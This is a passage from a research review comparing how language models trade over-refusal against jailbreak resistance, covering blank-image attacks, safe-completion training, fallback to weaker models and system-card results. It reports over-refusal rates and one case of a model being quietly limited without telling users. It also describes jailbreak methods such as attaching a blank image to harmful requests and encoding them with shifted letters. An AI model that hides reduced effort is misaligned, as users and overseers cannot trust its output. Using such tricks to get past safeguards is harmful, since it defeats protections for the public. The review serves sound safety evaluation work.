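The first row of the table matters when comparing models. If models differed only in their thresholds, the ones that over-refused least would always answer harmful requests most often. But models also differ greatly in discrimination, the ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, so a model that rarely over-refuses might have either a lax threshold or good discrimination.

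The results for commercial models are weak. Gupta and Tanwisuth tested the ten open models on 850 requests, but GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on only 28 to 30 each, because of the cost. If half of those requests were safe, a single extra refusal would change a model's over-refusal rate by about 7 percentage points. When they compared models on matching requests, the absolute values changed, but the effects on the threshold kept the same direction. They also counted everything except an outright refusal as an answer, including clarifying questions, which made up about a third of all replies and were twice as common as refusals.

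Attaching a blank image can also move the threshold. Zhang and colleagues repeated their 1,974 requests with a plain white picture attached. The threshold clearly shifted in 17 of the 22 settings, becoming stricter in 10 and looser in 7. The refusal rates for harmless and harmful requests both changed clearly in 14 settings, and in each of these the two rates moved in the same direction. Discrimination between the two kinds of request did not clearly change in 11 settings, fell in 8 and rose in 3.

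One version of LLaVA-1.5 behaved almost exactly like the worked model with a single threshold. Adding the blank image cut its refusal rate from 20.9% to 4.8% on harmless requests and from 61.8% to 29.3% on harmful ones, while its d′ stayed at 1.1. Someone who attached a blank image to every harmful request would have got nearly twice as many answers from this model. The same trick would have backfired with Qwen3-VL-2B, which became much stricter with the image and refused 74.1% of harmless requests, up from 40.0%.

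The picture's content made little difference. Across the 22 settings, the change in refusal rate caused by an ordinary photograph had a correlation of 0.97 with the change caused by the blank image. The image seems to act on the final decision to refuse. These models read from left to right, so an image placed after a request cannot affect how they process the request's words, but it still changed the refusal rate. In one model, Zhang and colleagues measured how the image altered the activations and added that change to the activations for text-only requests. Refusals rose by 21 percentage points, and a random change of the same size had no such effect.

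Both studies show that existing models have something like an adjustable refusal threshold, and that moving it affects harmless and harmful requests together. Neither study tested jailbreak prompts. Unlike a blank image, training on borderline requests also gives a model examples from which it could learn to distinguish harmless requests from harmful ones.

### Answers between refusal and compliance

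*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) explains why OpenAI has moved away from having models either fully answer a request or refuse it. In one example, OpenAI's o3 model fully answered a technical question about igniting fireworks material from a distance, but refused when the same question began "Tell me how to". Both versions asked for the same information, so whether the user got it depended only on the wording.

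Their alternative trains a model to choose between three kinds of response. It answers harmless requests directly, gives general information without usable detail when the policy restricts a subject, and declines with an explanation and safer suggestions when it can't safely help even in part. During reinforcement learning, one grader scores how well the response keeps to the policy (s, from 0 to 1) and another scores how helpful it is (h, from 0 to 1). The reward is

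r = h × s.

Suppose a full answer to a risky chemistry question scores h = 1 and s = 0.2, a general overview scores 0.6 and 1, and a bare refusal scores 0.1 and 1. Multiplying the two scores gives rewards of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1, so training favours the overview. The policy also changed, so a question about how car thieves operate now gets a broad summary of well-known methods, but a user who states an intention to cause harm still gets a refusal.

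In the worked model, partial answers split one threshold into two. Suppose a model answers fully when the harm score is below 1.0, answers partially between 1.0 and 2.0, and refuses above 2.0. The attackers still have a reach of 1.5.

| Response | Borderline requests | Jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 50.0% | 30.9% |
| Partial answer | 34.1% | 38.3% |
| Refusal | 15.9% | 30.9% |

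Refusals of borderline requests have fallen from 50% to 16%, and attackers get no more full answers than they did with a single threshold at 1.0, because the developer has not changed the threshold for giving dangerous detail. This works only if the partial answers are harmless. Yuan and colleagues note that people who disguise harmful requests often begin with a general discussion and then push for materials, quantities and other specifics. A model that always refused would give them no general discussion to build on.

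Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, which differed only in whether their safety training taught refusals or safe-completions. On 2,000 prompts from ChatGPT users, human reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses as safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. The safe-completion model also gave a third fewer clearly unsafe responses. Reviewers found its response more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

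This controlled comparison is good evidence that a model can help more with sensitive requests without becoming less safe overall. Safety fell slightly on openly malicious requests, although Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were mostly mild. The prompts were sampled from what users had sent, so the results show little about attackers who keep trying new wordings against a particular model. Yuan and colleagues also compared o3 with GPT-5, which had the new training. Among unsafe responses about biological risks, 42.7% of o3's were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. But the two models also differ in architecture, training data and general ability.

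Partial answers make jailbreak scores harder to interpret. In the table above, counting every reply except a refusal as a success would give an attack success rate of 69%, while counting only replies with dangerous detail would give 31%. The gap can be far larger in real tests. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tried eight attacks on three open models. When they translated requests into languages with little training data, the average success rate was 96.0% if they searched the replies for refusal phrases, and 2.7% if a language model graded how harmful the replies were. A model that moved from refusals to partial answers could therefore appear to lose nearly all its jailbreak resistance in one test and none in another.

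*ALTSTEER* (2026) takes a more cautious approach. It keeps the refusal boundary where it is and adds an explanation and a constructive alternative to refusals. The model still over-refuses, but this does less harm to the user. The margin argument doesn't apply because the boundary doesn't move.

Another graded response is to pass the request to a weaker model. When safety filters on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 flag a request about cybersecurity or biology, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers it. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic as saying that more than 95% of sessions involve no fallback. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that for requests about developing advanced language models, Anthropic at first limited Fable 5's effectiveness without telling the user, then switched to a visible fallback. A test that counted refusals would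 not have detected the hidden limits.

A developer who can fall back to a weaker model instead of refusing has reason to be stricter, because mistakes do less harm. In the worked model with equal numbers of borderline and jailbreak prompts, and both kinds of error treated as equally bad, the best threshold was 1.25. If falling back is half as bad for an honest user as a refusal, and the weaker model can't do serious harm, the best threshold drops to −0.14. The strong model would then answer only 5% of the jailbreak prompts instead of 40%, but the weaker model would handle 87% of the borderline requests.

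### Successive releases

Developers publish system cards for most major models, describing the tests they ran and the safeguards they added. Many cards report both over-refusal and responses to harmful requests, so cards from successive releases show roughly how both have changed.

OpenAI's o1 was an early model to improve on both measures. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company taught o1 the text of its safety policies and trained it to reason about them before answering. In one example, a user encoded a request for untraceable payment methods by shifting the letters of the alphabet. The model decoded the request, identified the trick, and refused. Compared with GPT-4o, o1 did better on jailbreak prompts from the StrongREJECT test and refused fewer of the safe prompts in XSTest. The open models in the blank-image study became more permissive when they reasoned,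 so o1's gains on jailbreak prompts probably came partly from what OpenAI taught it to reason about.

Later releases have gone in several directions:

| Newer model | Compared with | Harmful requests | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | GPT-4o | Handled better | Lower |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 | Handled better | Lower |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Handled better | Higher |
| Claude Sonnet 5, on cybersecurity tests | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Handled better | Higher |
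| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Other recent Claude models | Handled slightly worse | Rare |

The last three rows look more like a trade-off. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* reports harmless responses to 98.76% of harmful requests. *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, a review of the Opus 4.5 card, gives a figure of 99.78% for that model and reports that refusals of harmless requests on sensitive subjects rose from 0.13% to 0.23%. Anthropic says Sonnet 5 refuses malicious requests in the company's coding tool much more reliably, but also over-refuses more. Mythos 5.1 moved in the opposite direction, and Anthropic calls its results mixed.

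But not every recent Claude model shows this trade-off. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 kept a high rate of harmless responses while having among the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. It also found that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 very rarely over-refused and handled harmful requests about as well as earlier models, though they did somewhat worse in conversations about suicide and self-harm. These tests mostly use plain requests, and scores above 98% leave little room to detect a change. A looser boundary can leave such scores almost unchanged while making jailbreaks much easier, as in the worked model.

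OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has better evidence because it also tests jailbreak prompts. Astra handled harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 while refusing fewer harmless ones. It was also harder to jailbreak. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that it refused 91.5% of a set of jailbreak prompts about cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The comparison on fixed jailbreak prompts favours Astra, the newer model, because OpenAI's attacking models wrote those prompts to defeat earlier GPT models. Mowshowitz writes in *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* that Astra "gets to 'move last'". To check that Astra hadn't just learned to recognise familiar attacks, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker that had produced none of Astra's training data.

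OpenAI also used attackers that adapt to the model's replies over several turns, which can reveal the adaptive effect that saved prompts miss. The model passed only if it resisted every attempt within a given budget. This is a demanding standard, since a model with a 99% chance of resisting each of 100 independent attempts would resist them all only 37% of the time. Astra did better than its predecessors on this test too, though Mowshowitz notes that its worst-case results were far from perfect.

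### What changes between releases

Astra shows that a model can over-refuse less than its predecessor and still be harder to jailbreak. It doesn't show that answering more harmless requests had no cost, because OpenAI added new training against jailbreaks at the same time. The worked model shows how this could hide a loss:

| | Borderline requests refused | Attack success rate (b = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
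| Old model | 50% | 31% |
| New model, looser threshold and better at detecting harm | 31% | 16% |
| New model, better at detecting harm only | 50% | 7% |

Here the new training raised the average harm score of harmful requests by one unit, and the developer also raised the threshold from 1.0 to 1.5. The released model (second row) beats the old one (first row) on both measures. But raising the threshold more than doubled the number of successful jailbreaks compared with the model the developer could have released instead (third row). The margin argument is about this last difference, which a system card doesn't show because it compares the first row with the second.

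General ability also changes between releases. A more capable model may be better at understanding disguised requests, which would help it tell harmful requests from harmless ones even if the safety training stayed the same. It may also give more useful answers to the harmful requests it fails to refuse, so the same attack success rate can mean more harm.

Overall scores can also combine a looser boundary on some subjects with a stricter one on others. Astra refused fewer harmless requests overall, but in a system card passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI found that it refused notably more often than earlier models in some tests of dangerous biological capability. The boundary can also depend on the user. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes training Astra so that the company can make it more conservative for people it has flagged as high-risk. This option lets a developer answer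 more borderline requests from most users while staying stricter with suspected attackers.

OpenAI warns that scores from different system cards are generally not comparable, because its policies, graders and data sets change over time. The same caution applies to the figures above for Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, whose scores on harmful requests come from different cards.

Finally, users rarely deal with a model alone, because products usually add filters or instructions. OpenAI ran Astra's jailbreak tests without its product filters, which make jailbreaks much harder but sometimes block legitimate work. If a company trains a model to refuse less and relies on a strict filter to catch what gets through, the model's own over-refusal rate will understate how often users have legitimate requests blocked. Anthropic found that Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where the system prompt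 includes safety instructions, than when developers used it without a system prompt.

Anthropic applies something close to the margin argument to its filters. Because Fable 5.1 is more capable at cyberattacks, the company chose "a wider safety margin" and accepted that the filters would block some harmless and borderline uses. These filters trigger more easily than Opus 5's but make fewer mistakes than Fable 5's did at launch. Anthropic has found no jailbreak of critical severity for Fable 5.1. However, it had also updated the filters since Fable 5's launch, so this case can't separate the effect of blocking less from that of detecting harm more accurately.
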